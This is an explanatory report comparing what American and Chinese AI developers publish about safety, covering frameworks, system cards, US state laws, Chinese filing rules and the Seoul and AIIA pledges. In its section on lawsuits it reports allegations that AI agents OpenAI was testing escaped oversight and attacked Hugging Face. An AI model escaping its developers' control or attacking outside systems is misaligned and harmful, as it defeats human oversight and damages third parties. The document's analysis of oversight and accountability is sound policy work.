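# What American and Chinese AI developers publish about safety, and what each side can learn from it

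## What the documents are and what a foreign government wants from them

A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and the American ones publish much more about the dangers of their models. As of December 2026, the leading American developers publish standing rules for dealing with severe risks, and they release a long report on tests and safeguards with each major model. Most Chinese developers release their models for anyone to download for free, with a technical report on how they trained the model and how well it performs. Those reports usually contain little about whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

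The contrast has exceptions, most of them recent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which assesses nine companies twice a year, found that as of 3 June 2026 all five American companies in the index had published rules for severe risks, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had not. DeepSeek then published a risk management policy on 3 December, so the finding no longer holds for that company. Safety test results for particular models are still scarce. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis could find them for only 3.6% of 857 Chinese releases. But Tencent recently issued an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of severe risks. Thorbecke, in the Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), called Tencent the first major Chinese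 AI company to do so.

### The developers

The five American developers covered here are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which builds Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute rated Meta and xAI well below the other three on safety.

The Chinese field is more crowded. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. DeepSeek, a start-up from Hangzhou, is the best known abroad. Its R1 model shocked investors in January 2025, and the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the biggest one-day loss in market value of any company in American stock market history. Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun are also start-ups. Z.ai used to be called Zhipu AI, and its older pledges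 are under that name. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance are large technology companies with big businesses outside AI. Of their models, Alibaba's Qwen models are probably the most important for a foreign reader, because developers all over the world build on them.

Unlike China's commercial AI developers, the Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research body. In 2025 it published a detailed procedure for managing severe risks with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* treated this as a significant step forward. The procedure is the laboratory's own, so it does not show what rules DeepSeek or Alibaba follow.

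### The basic terms

A model's weights are the numbers set during training that determine how it responds to an input. A model has open weights when anyone can download, run and alter them. A hospital that downloads DeepSeek's R1, for example, can run it on its own computers and retrain it on its own records, and DeepSeek cannot take it back. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and customers use it through a website or a programming interface. Chinese developers tend to release open models and American developers closed ones, but OpenAI has released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and Alibaba has kept the most powerful version of its latest flagship closed.

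Guardrails are the filters and monitors that a developer runs around a hosted model. A typical one checks a conversation for questions about growing a dangerous pathogen and blocks the answer before the user sees it. People who download a model's weights don't get these guardrails. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), an article by Liu Xiaojie for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that DeepSeek therefore turns the guardrails off when it tests any model that it plans to release openly. Readers of any developer's test results need to know whether the guardrails were on. A chatbot on a company's website may refuse nearly every dangerous request, but a foreign government can learn very little from those refusals about what the same model will do when someone runs it on their own computer.

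A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help with or carry out severe harm. In a cyber evaluation, a tester might give the model a piece of software and see whether it can find an unknown flaw and write a working attack. Anthropic's Mythos model can do this on a large scale. According to the Future of Life Institute, it found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, at a cost that could fall below $50 a run. These tests can underestimate a model that refuses to cooperate or lacks the right tools. Careful developers therefore test a version that they have trained to be helpful with everything, and give it software that lets it work through a task in many steps. This is called elicitation. If a report doesn't describe it, readers can't tell whether a poor result reflects an incapable model or an inadequate test.

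A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's rules require stronger safeguards or a halt. DeepSeek's new policy, for example, requires an internal committee to approve the release of a model's weights if the model matches the strongest existing open-weight model in an area such as cyberattacks. A threshold can also describe an ability directly, such as guiding a novice through making a known biological weapon.

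A safety framework combines these pieces into a developer's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and for responding when a model is found dangerous. The main American examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies from several countries promised to write such documents. Chinese companies signed a partly similar domestic pledge, the AIIA commitments, that December.

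A system card, which some developers call a "model card", reports the tests that the developer ran on one model, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Tencent's document on Hy4 is a Chinese example. When Tencent (2026) announced the model on 4 November, it promised the weights and system cards "in the coming days". Readers should always check when a card comes out. If it comes out before or with the weights, people can at least read about the risks before downloading the model, but nobody can use a later card to stop the release.

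The framework and the card are most useful together, because the framework is a promise about models that may not exist yet, and the card lists results without the rule that should have governed them. A reader with only the card cannot know whether a worrying score should have delayed the launch.

### Why a government reads a rival's documents

A government can pass laws that open its own companies' laboratories to inspectors, but it has no such power over a rival country's companies, and it can learn little about them from public sources. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, noted that Western observers of Chinese AI companies mostly read technical papers and follow the news. They added job advertisements, reasoning that a company has to reveal something about its plans to hire the right people. The method is clever, but the need for it shows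 how little other information is available. Asking the companies directly works only sometimes. When the Future of Life Institute sent its survey to nine developers in April 2026, Z.ai answered, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not.

Diplomacy has not helped officials work out what a particular company does when a model fails a test. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke, the official Chinese account gave the subject one line, and Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without any details.

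One reason to want that information is fear of an accident abroad. In *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a researcher writing on the forum LessWrong said the United States led China in AI by no more than a year, and was therefore nearly as worried about a catastrophe from Chinese AI as about one from American AI. The researcher wanted Chinese companies to test for dangerous capabilities before each release and to follow published safety policies, but also called the American companies' own steps insufficient.

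"Abroad" is also slightly misleading, because someone in the United States could run a Chinese model the same day it is posted online. Meinhardt and colleagues reported that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, between August 2024 and August 2025, against 15.8% for American developers. In September 2025, 63% of the new modified models on the site were based on Chinese ones. Download counts are a crude measure of use, but they are enough to show that a dangerous Chinese model would not stay in China.

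Governments also fear being overtaken if they alone are careful. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a 2026 podcast episode, describes this fear in American policy arguments, where one person proposes a duty or a pause and another replies that China will never slow down, so any restraint helps Beijing. The host spent two weeks in China that July and thinks the reply is mostly wrong. The reply is a claim about how Chinese developers behave, so their documents are part of the evidence for or against it.

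The American frameworks now reflect the same fear. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own, and the Future of Life Institute found that some of them now cite conditions about what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a wider slowdown, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time and in a way that others can verify. This makes it more important to read Chinese documents correctly, because an American company that wrongly believes its rivals have no safeguards could relax its own and make its models less safe.

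A reader in Beijing has reason to worry about both things too. Chinese computers run many of the operating systems and browsers in which Mythos found flaws, so Anthropic's decisions about who may use such a model affect China directly. As for being overtaken, American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on China's main AI conference, reports that several people said these limits can harm safety by leaving laboratories with less computing power for tests. That argument is convenient for anyone who wants the controls lifted, but it is plausible, since thorough evaluations of a large model use a lot of computing power.

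Government readers are rarely neutral. *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, presents Chinese open models as part of a contest that will shape the global balance of power for decades. An official who shares that view will study a system card for signs of the rival's strength as well as its care about safety. The official may also be tempted to read ungenerously, because a rival's carelessness can be used as an excuse for not slowing down.

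### The reader's four questions

A foreign government reads a developer's documents to find out what the developer tests for, what result would make it hold a model back, who makes that decision, and whether the developer does what it says.

The question about testing is hard to answer because "safety" covers several different things. According to the Asia Society, Chinese authorities focus mainly on information security and content control, and Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with the rules. A Chinese company can therefore run many safety tests without checking whether its model can help someone make a nerve agent, so the reader has to look for the specific severe harms a document names. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's policy lists cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful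 manipulation and loss of control. American documents also have gaps. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no data from xAI on whether its models can automate AI research, and thought Meta's framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks.

A document should define the result that would stop a release clearly enough that two people with the same data would agree on whether the model had reached it. Most existing documents do this poorly. The same reviewers complained that thresholds are rarely quantitative, and that xAI has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release. A foreign government cannot do much with a promise to act on "unacceptable" risk if the developer alone judges what is unacceptable.

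To learn who decides on a release, a reader has to find out whether anyone can refuse the people who want to launch. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. An American reader will also wonder about the state's role in Chinese companies' decisions. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) points out that Chinese industry has more explicit ties to government than Western companies do, so an internal committee may not have the last word. A Chinese reader can fairly ask the same about America. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release.

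The hardest question for outsiders to answer is whether a developer does what it says. The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Some conduct is visible, such as when a developer releases weights or rewrites a pledge, but much of it is not. 刘 reported that OpenAI had paused the training of an internal model to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. If true, these are serious acts of restraint, but an official in Beijing has no obvious way to confirm either.

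A lack of published information is just as hard to interpret. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, released evaluations in July 2025 of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated nine of them as medium risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains that the think tank has found high risks in some Chinese models but mostly doesn't name them. So some testing in China produces results that a foreign reader cannot match to a product. Companies may also take precautions that no framework describes, and an analyst who only counts published frameworks would miss them. For example, Thorbecke reported that Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, and that Z.ai had carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages.

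## Finding out whether a document was required by law

Before reading a developer's document closely, an analyst should find out whether the law required the developer to publish it. A company that publishes something it could have kept to itself reveals a little about its intentions, but one that publishes to avoid a fine mainly reveals that it prefers to obey the law. An analyst trying to judge sincerity looks for costly signals, which are acts or statements that an insincere party would find hard to imitate. A compulsory document is a poor signal of this kind because careful and careless companies both have to produce it.

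A compulsory document may be more reliable than a voluntary one. If a law punishes false statements, even a cynical company has a reason to get its facts right. That matters to a foreign government, which usually can't check the facts itself.

### What American state laws demand

The US federal government does not require AI developers to publish safety documents. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, describes a federal approach based on conditions for government purchases and voluntary testing before release. Three states have gone further, starting with California.

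The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. Such a developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe what safeguards the developer applies and how it sets capability thresholds, uses outside testers, protects unreleased weights and handles risks from using its models internally. The developer must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

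For each model, SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish, by the day of release, summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card with this information counts, so the cards that accompany the largest American models are now partly required by law. A risk is catastrophic only if the model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. A developer can therefore comply without assessing whether its model could manipulate voters.

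California's public records law exempts two kinds of report that AI developers must send the state. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, and developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. An analyst in Beijing who finds no public record of an incident at an American laboratory therefore can't conclude that none happened. Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or US national security, but they generally have to describe what kind of material they removed and why.

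New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will add similar duties from 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York amended an earlier version to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. All three laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
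|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
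| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

The audits could be the most useful part for a foreign reader. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain each deviation. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) adds that the auditor may see unredacted documents, and that neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the auditor checks compliance, so a developer could pass by fully following a weak framework.

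All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a large developer carries out its framework. California and New York exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue limit, and a negligible share of Google's.

Lawsuits are probably a stronger deterrent. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI after AI agents that the company was testing attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state did not need a special AI law to sue, because the complaint relies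 on older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The allegations are still unproven, but the case shows that an American company can be sued over its public assurances about safety.

### What American developers still choose for themselves

Before 2026, no American law required a safety framework. SB 53 includes a finding that the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported enough. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Meta and xAI followed in 2025, before California's governor signed the bill. The first thing to look up is therefore when a framework, or a passage in it, first appeared. A developer that described its use of outside testers in 2024 did so by choice, but one that added the description in January 2026 may have done so because the law lists it as a topic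 to cover.

The laws also leave most of the substance to the developer. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its thresholds but doesn't set any, and it never requires a halt. A developer could comply with thresholds so high that no model would reach them for years. So readers can no longer infer much from the presence of a section on thresholds. They can infer more from a specific threshold with a specific consequence, and arguably more than they could in 2024, because a large developer that breaks its own framework now breaks the law. The risk of a penalty also gives a cautious legal department a good reason to prefer vague wording.

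Legal compliance should not be mistaken for goodwill. The Future of Life Institute's index reports that all five American companies had frameworks in June 2026. By then, any of the five above California's size limits would have risked a fine for not having one, so a Chinese official would be wrong to conclude from this alone that American developers are unusually conscientious. It would also be wrong to dismiss the frameworks entirely, because all five companies had written one before they had to, and those early versions are the best evidence of what the companies wanted to do. The current versions are better evidence of what the companies can be held to.

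The legal requirements could change again. Davis Polk notes that a December 2025 presidential order called for action against the "most onerous and excessive" state AI laws, possibly including lawsuits. If the courts struck down the three laws or Congress overrode them, anything developers still published would be voluntary again, and so would reveal more about them.

### What a Chinese company files before launch

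China's main AI rules require companies to report to the government before launch, and the public sees very little of the result. The rules apply to services in China with what regulators call "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilization capabilities". These terms cover chatbots, search engines and most other products that let many people receive or spread information. The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship.

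The CAC reviews only completed models, so the company must finish the model before it files a description of its algorithm. Jernite and colleagues report that, for a large language model, the company must also disclose the number of parameters, the architecture and how the system produces answers. It must document where the training data came from, show that it acquired the data legally, explain how it filtered out illegal or harmful material, and state the ratio of domestic to foreign data.

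The company then carries out a security self-assessment, testing the model on sensitive prompts. The national cybersecurity standards committee set out the details in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (2024), and a similar national standard followed in 2025. The 2024 document requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. The company tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The second sample includes questions about Chinese politics and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China.

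These tests have pass marks, which most American frameworks don't offer, but they mostly cover content. The 2024 document also tells companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons, but it sets no tests for those dangers.

The company submits its test results, test questions and list of blocked keywords to the CAC's provincial office, and the national office makes the final decision. Qian found in *China's AI Landscape* that the process typically takes two to five months. After approval, the company must display its filing number, link to the public record and disclose the basic principles of its algorithm. The test results remain with the company and the regulators.

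Qian examined more than 6,000 records in the public registry and found that they generally list families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry and later updates aren't shown. An analyst can therefore confirm from the registry that DeepSeek went through a review, but not which version the officials saw. The system doesn't cover internal use, military research or overseas operations. The law requires filing, and dozens of cities offer between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing, so a filing isn't evidence of unusual caution.

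If a Chinese company offers a model to the public in China, somebody has almost certainly tested it for safety, even if the technical report contains no safety results. The company had to test at least the version that it filed, and the government has the results. But an American analyst can't assume that those results cover the dangers that worry Washington. The company may or may not have tested for weapons risks, and its silence is weak evidence either way.

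### Labels and ethics committees

Foreign readers can also misinterpret what Chinese companies publish because of two other sets of rules. The first, in force since September 2025, requires companies to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Some labels must be visible to users, and others go into the file's metadata. A page about labelling in a Chinese company's safety material is therefore usually there because of the law, and it doesn't indicate whether the model is dangerous.

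The ethics rules, trial measures in force since December 2023, are more relevant. They require companies and research institutes that work on AI to set up an ethics review committee if their research touches on sensitive ethical questions. For some kinds of work, outside experts must review the committee's decision. An ethics committee mentioned in a Chinese document, such as DeepSeek's new policy, may therefore only be the one the law requires, though a Western reader could take it for a voluntary restraint of the kind some American companies advertise. To tell the difference, the reader can look for powers that the law doesn't require, such as a veto over releasing weights.

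### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

On 14 September 2026 China released a document that comes much closer to American concerns. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) described it to English-speaking readers as issued by the Chinese government, which makes it sound like regulation. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) identified the issuer more exactly as the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, which wrote it under the CAC's guidance with research institutes and companies. It is the framework's third version in three years.

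TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale. The preface also describes signs that AI is starting to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and raises the question of whether AI could develop beyond human prediction and control. Preventing loss of control is one of the framework's five principles. The framework also includes safety guidelines for developers and a long appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.

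None of this is binding. In an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng said the framework isn't compulsory but called it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. A Chinese developer that follows it is doing more than the law requires, but also knows that its regulator helped to write the advice.

The framework matters for a claim by SemiAnalysis, the research firm that counted Chinese safety results. The firm says no Chinese rule bases duties on a model's training compute or capability. The claim appears to be right about compute. The filing rules have no equivalent of California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. They depend on a service's influence over public opinion, and although companies must report a model's parameter count, a higher count brings no extra duties.

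The claim about capability is slightly too strong. The ethics measures require the extra expert review for highly autonomous decision-making systems in settings that involve risks to safety or health, and autonomy is a capability. But this category is narrow, and a general-purpose chatbot would not normally fall into it. Framework 3.0 also has an appendix on grading risks. The 2025 version graded them by a system's level of intelligence, how people use it and on what scale. Chinese officials have therefore considered tying precautions to capability, but have not made this a general legal duty.

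### Foreign laws that reach Chinese developers

A Chinese developer that sells abroad may also have to obey foreign laws, which would make some of its publications less voluntary than they look. SB 53 does not mention a developer's nationality. The RAISE Act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so posting open weights that New Yorkers can download might well count as deployment there.

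In practice the size limit probably excludes most Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen3.8, one of the largest on Jernite and colleagues' list, has 2.4 trillion parameters, and its name indicates that about 95 billion are active at a time. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. If Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens, as it reported for the earlier Qwen3, training Qwen3.8 would have taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the American limit. This estimate is rough, because Alibaba may have used more data and the laws also count later rounds of training. Alibaba's closed models may also be larger.

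New York will soon provide a better test. The New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires large developers to file a statement that names their owners, and fines them $1,000 for each day they are late. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed. If a Chinese company is on the list in 2027, readers will know that it considers itself covered. If none is, the companies may be below the limits, or they may be ignoring a law that New York would struggle to enforce in China.

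The European Union's AI Act reaches further, applying to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* lists the basic duties, which include keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Open models are exempt from some of these duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By the estimate above, Qwen3.8 would exceed that threshold. Its developer would then have to assess and reduce severe risks, and could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

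The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties, and developers that don't sign it still have to obey the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to write a safety framework and to send a report on each covered model to the EU's AI Office, which may see much more than the public does. When the European Commission published the signatories in August 2025, they included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, Meta had refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list. Companies can join later, so an analyst should check the current list.

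The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 has almost the same list. No Chinese law required DeepSeek to publish it, so the policy seems voluntary, but the company may have been preparing for European regulators. The two lists could also be similar because both drew on the same research.

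## Checking safety pledges against what the signers then published

Outsiders can use a public pledge to check whether a developer does what it says, without access to its laboratory. They read the pledge, note any deadline, list which companies signed and when, and then look for what the companies promised to produce. This works best when companies have promised to publish a document, because anyone can see whether the document exists. It works badly for promises about conduct inside a company, because a developer that promises to test every model may do so without publishing anything, or may quietly stop.

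Signing a pledge costs very little, so an analyst should give most weight to what companies did after they signed.

### What companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments, which 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East had signed. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), any signer without a safety framework would publish one before the next AI summit. That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, so the companies had almost nine months.

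AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has an unofficial copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It also promised to explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of situations that would cross them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. If it could not keep the risks below the thresholds, it would have to follow its commitment "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

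The signers also agreed to report publicly on how they were carrying out these promises, and to explain how governments, academics and other outsiders were involved in assessing their models. They could withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society. But they were supposed to share those details with trusted parties such as their home governments, so American and Chinese officials may each know things about their own country's signers that the other side never will.

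The text has two weaknesses that matter to a foreign reader. Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its model has crossed them. The commitments also apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company whose best model trails the leaders could argue that it doesn't need a framework yet. That would be a poor argument, since the company presumably knew how its models compared when it signed.

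### Which signers published a framework

Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signers, although Singer reports that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit. Two more Chinese companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, identified them as MiniMax and 01.AI, a start-up founded by the former Google executive Kai-Fu Lee. The American chipmaker Nvidia and Magic, a Californian start-up, joined on the same day, bringing the total to 20 signers, three of them Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

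METR, an American non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, tracks which signers have published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve by December 2025. METR had already counted twelve in the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so no signer that missed the deadline by more than a few weeks published one later that year. In the December edition, METR also recorded which frameworks contained thresholds and conditions for halting work. The table combines these findings for the American and Chinese signers.

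| Signer | Signed | Framework first published | Thresholds | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | May 2024 | September 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (US) | May 2024 | December 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google (US) | May 2024 | May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta (US) | May 2024 | By March 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft (US) | May 2024 | By March 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
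| Amazon (US) | May 2024 | By March 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI (US) | May 2024 | By March 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic (US) | February 2025 | By March 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia (US) | February 2025 | By March 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| IBM (US) | May 2024 | None by December 2025 | – | – | – |
| Inflection AI (US) | May 2024 | None by December 2025 | – | – | – |
| Z.ai (China) | May 2024 | None by June 2026 | – | – | – |
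| MiniMax (China) | February 2025 | None by December 2025 | – | – | – |
| 01.AI (China) | February 2025 | None by December 2025 | – | – | – |

Nine of the eleven American signers published a framework and none of the three Chinese signers did, but three companies are too few for a foreign government to conclude much about Chinese industry as a whole. Of the six signers from other countries, Naver, G42 and Cohere published frameworks, while Samsung, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi broke their promise to do so. Mistral, France's leading developer, missed a deadline tied to a summit in Paris. The Future of Life Institute found that it still had no framework in June 2026.

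Lack of resources only partly excuses the Chinese start-ups. Magic is also a start-up, and it had a framework by the month after it signed.

IBM and Samsung show why an analyst has to read each document. IBM published a summary of the AI governance practices it already had. Samsung published an "on-device AI Safety Framework", so an analyst who searched only for titles would have marked its promise as kept. METR did not count either document, because the signers had promised a framework for severe risks.

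Publishing a framework is also a low standard for keeping the pledge. Only five of the nine American frameworks included thresholds, conditions for halting release and conditions for halting development, all of which the Seoul text requires in some form. The Midas Project (2025), which tracks AI companies' promises, applied a stricter test just after the Paris summit and concluded that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept their pledges.

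The frameworks have also changed since then. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Version 3.0, from February 2026, retreated from pausing, and the Future of Life Institute has called on Anthropic to reverse that change. Some American developers now make a halt conditional on what competitors do, but the Seoul text contains no such exception. It does allow companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons, though reading that as permission to drop the promise itself would be a stretch. A Chinese analyst could reasonably conclude that the leading American companies published their frameworks as promised but later weakened their most important commitment.

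When Z.ai signed in Seoul, its chief executive, Peng Zhang, called robust safety measures imperative. In October 2025 he also signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. None of the top executives at the eight other companies in the Future of Life Institute's index signed that letter. Yet eight months later Z.ai still had no framework. Zhang may be entirely sincere, but a framework would have set specific requirements for Z.ai's next model, and the letter did not.

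### The AIIA commitments

Chinese companies also have a pledge, the AI Safety Commitments, which the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) released in December 2024. China's industry ministry guides the alliance, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state think tank that also evaluates Chinese models, is its secretariat.

The first 17 signers included most of the important Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, SenseTime, iFlytek and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. The others were Ant, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary. Moonshot and StepFun were not on the list. The English translation in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) renders MiniMax as "Xiyu", 01.AI as "Zero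 One Everything" and DeepSeek as "DeepQuest", so a search for "DeepSeek" in that text finds nothing.

The pledge has six clauses, most of which have a rough equivalent in the Seoul text.

| AIIA clause | What the companies promised | Closest promise in Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| I. Safety teams | Appoint a head of AI safety and a specialist team; set "realistic" risk baselines; take appropriate precautions with open-source releases | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources for safety |
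| II. Testing | Have experts try to make each model misbehave before a release or update; test large models in fields such as healthcare, finance and law | Test for severe and novel threats, and assess risks before release |
| III. Data | Detect training data that someone has deliberately corrupted; encrypt user data and restrict access to it | None |
| IV. Infrastructure | Look for security weaknesses in hardware and software; prepare for incidents | Protect unreleased model weights |
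| V. Transparency | Disclose safety measures; inform the public of a model's abilities, limits and potential risks | Report abilities and limits, and publish a safety framework |
| VI. Research | Study risks from AI agents and robots, including "uncontrollable elements"; share the findings | Prioritise research on the risks AI poses to society |

AI Frontiers wrote that the AIIA commitments closely mirror the Seoul ones, and Singer found enough shared wording to think that the Seoul text directly inspired them. The comparison is fair for topics such as testing and transparency, but the AIIA text has no thresholds and no promise to hold back a dangerous model, which are the core of the Seoul commitments.

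The "risk baselines" in the first clause are the closest thing to a threshold. Companies don't have to publish their baselines, connect them to severe harm or do anything in particular when a model doesn't meet them. The testing clause names education and law but not weapons or cyberattacks. A company could therefore keep all six promises without deciding what would make it cancel a release.

Singer suggests that Beijing may have seen red lines as too restrictive when it wanted to show support for AI after its crackdown on technology companies. That is plausible, though the Chinese government evidently did not prevent Zhipu from accepting red lines earlier in Seoul, or MiniMax and 01.AI from accepting them two months after they signed the AIIA text.

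The AIIA text is stronger than the Seoul text in a few places. It covers data security in more detail and, unlike the Seoul text, specifically mentions open-source releases. Those releases are what worries foreign governments most about Chinese models, but the signers unfortunately promised only "appropriate" measures.

The ministry's involvement makes the pledge harder to interpret. A Chinese company may have signed mainly to stay on good terms with officials, which makes its signature weaker evidence of concern about safety. The company may also have more to lose than a Seoul signer by ignoring the pledge. Singer notes that recommendations and a pledge from AIIA working groups in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The AIIA commitments might therefore be better evidence of future Chinese law than of any particular signer's intentions.

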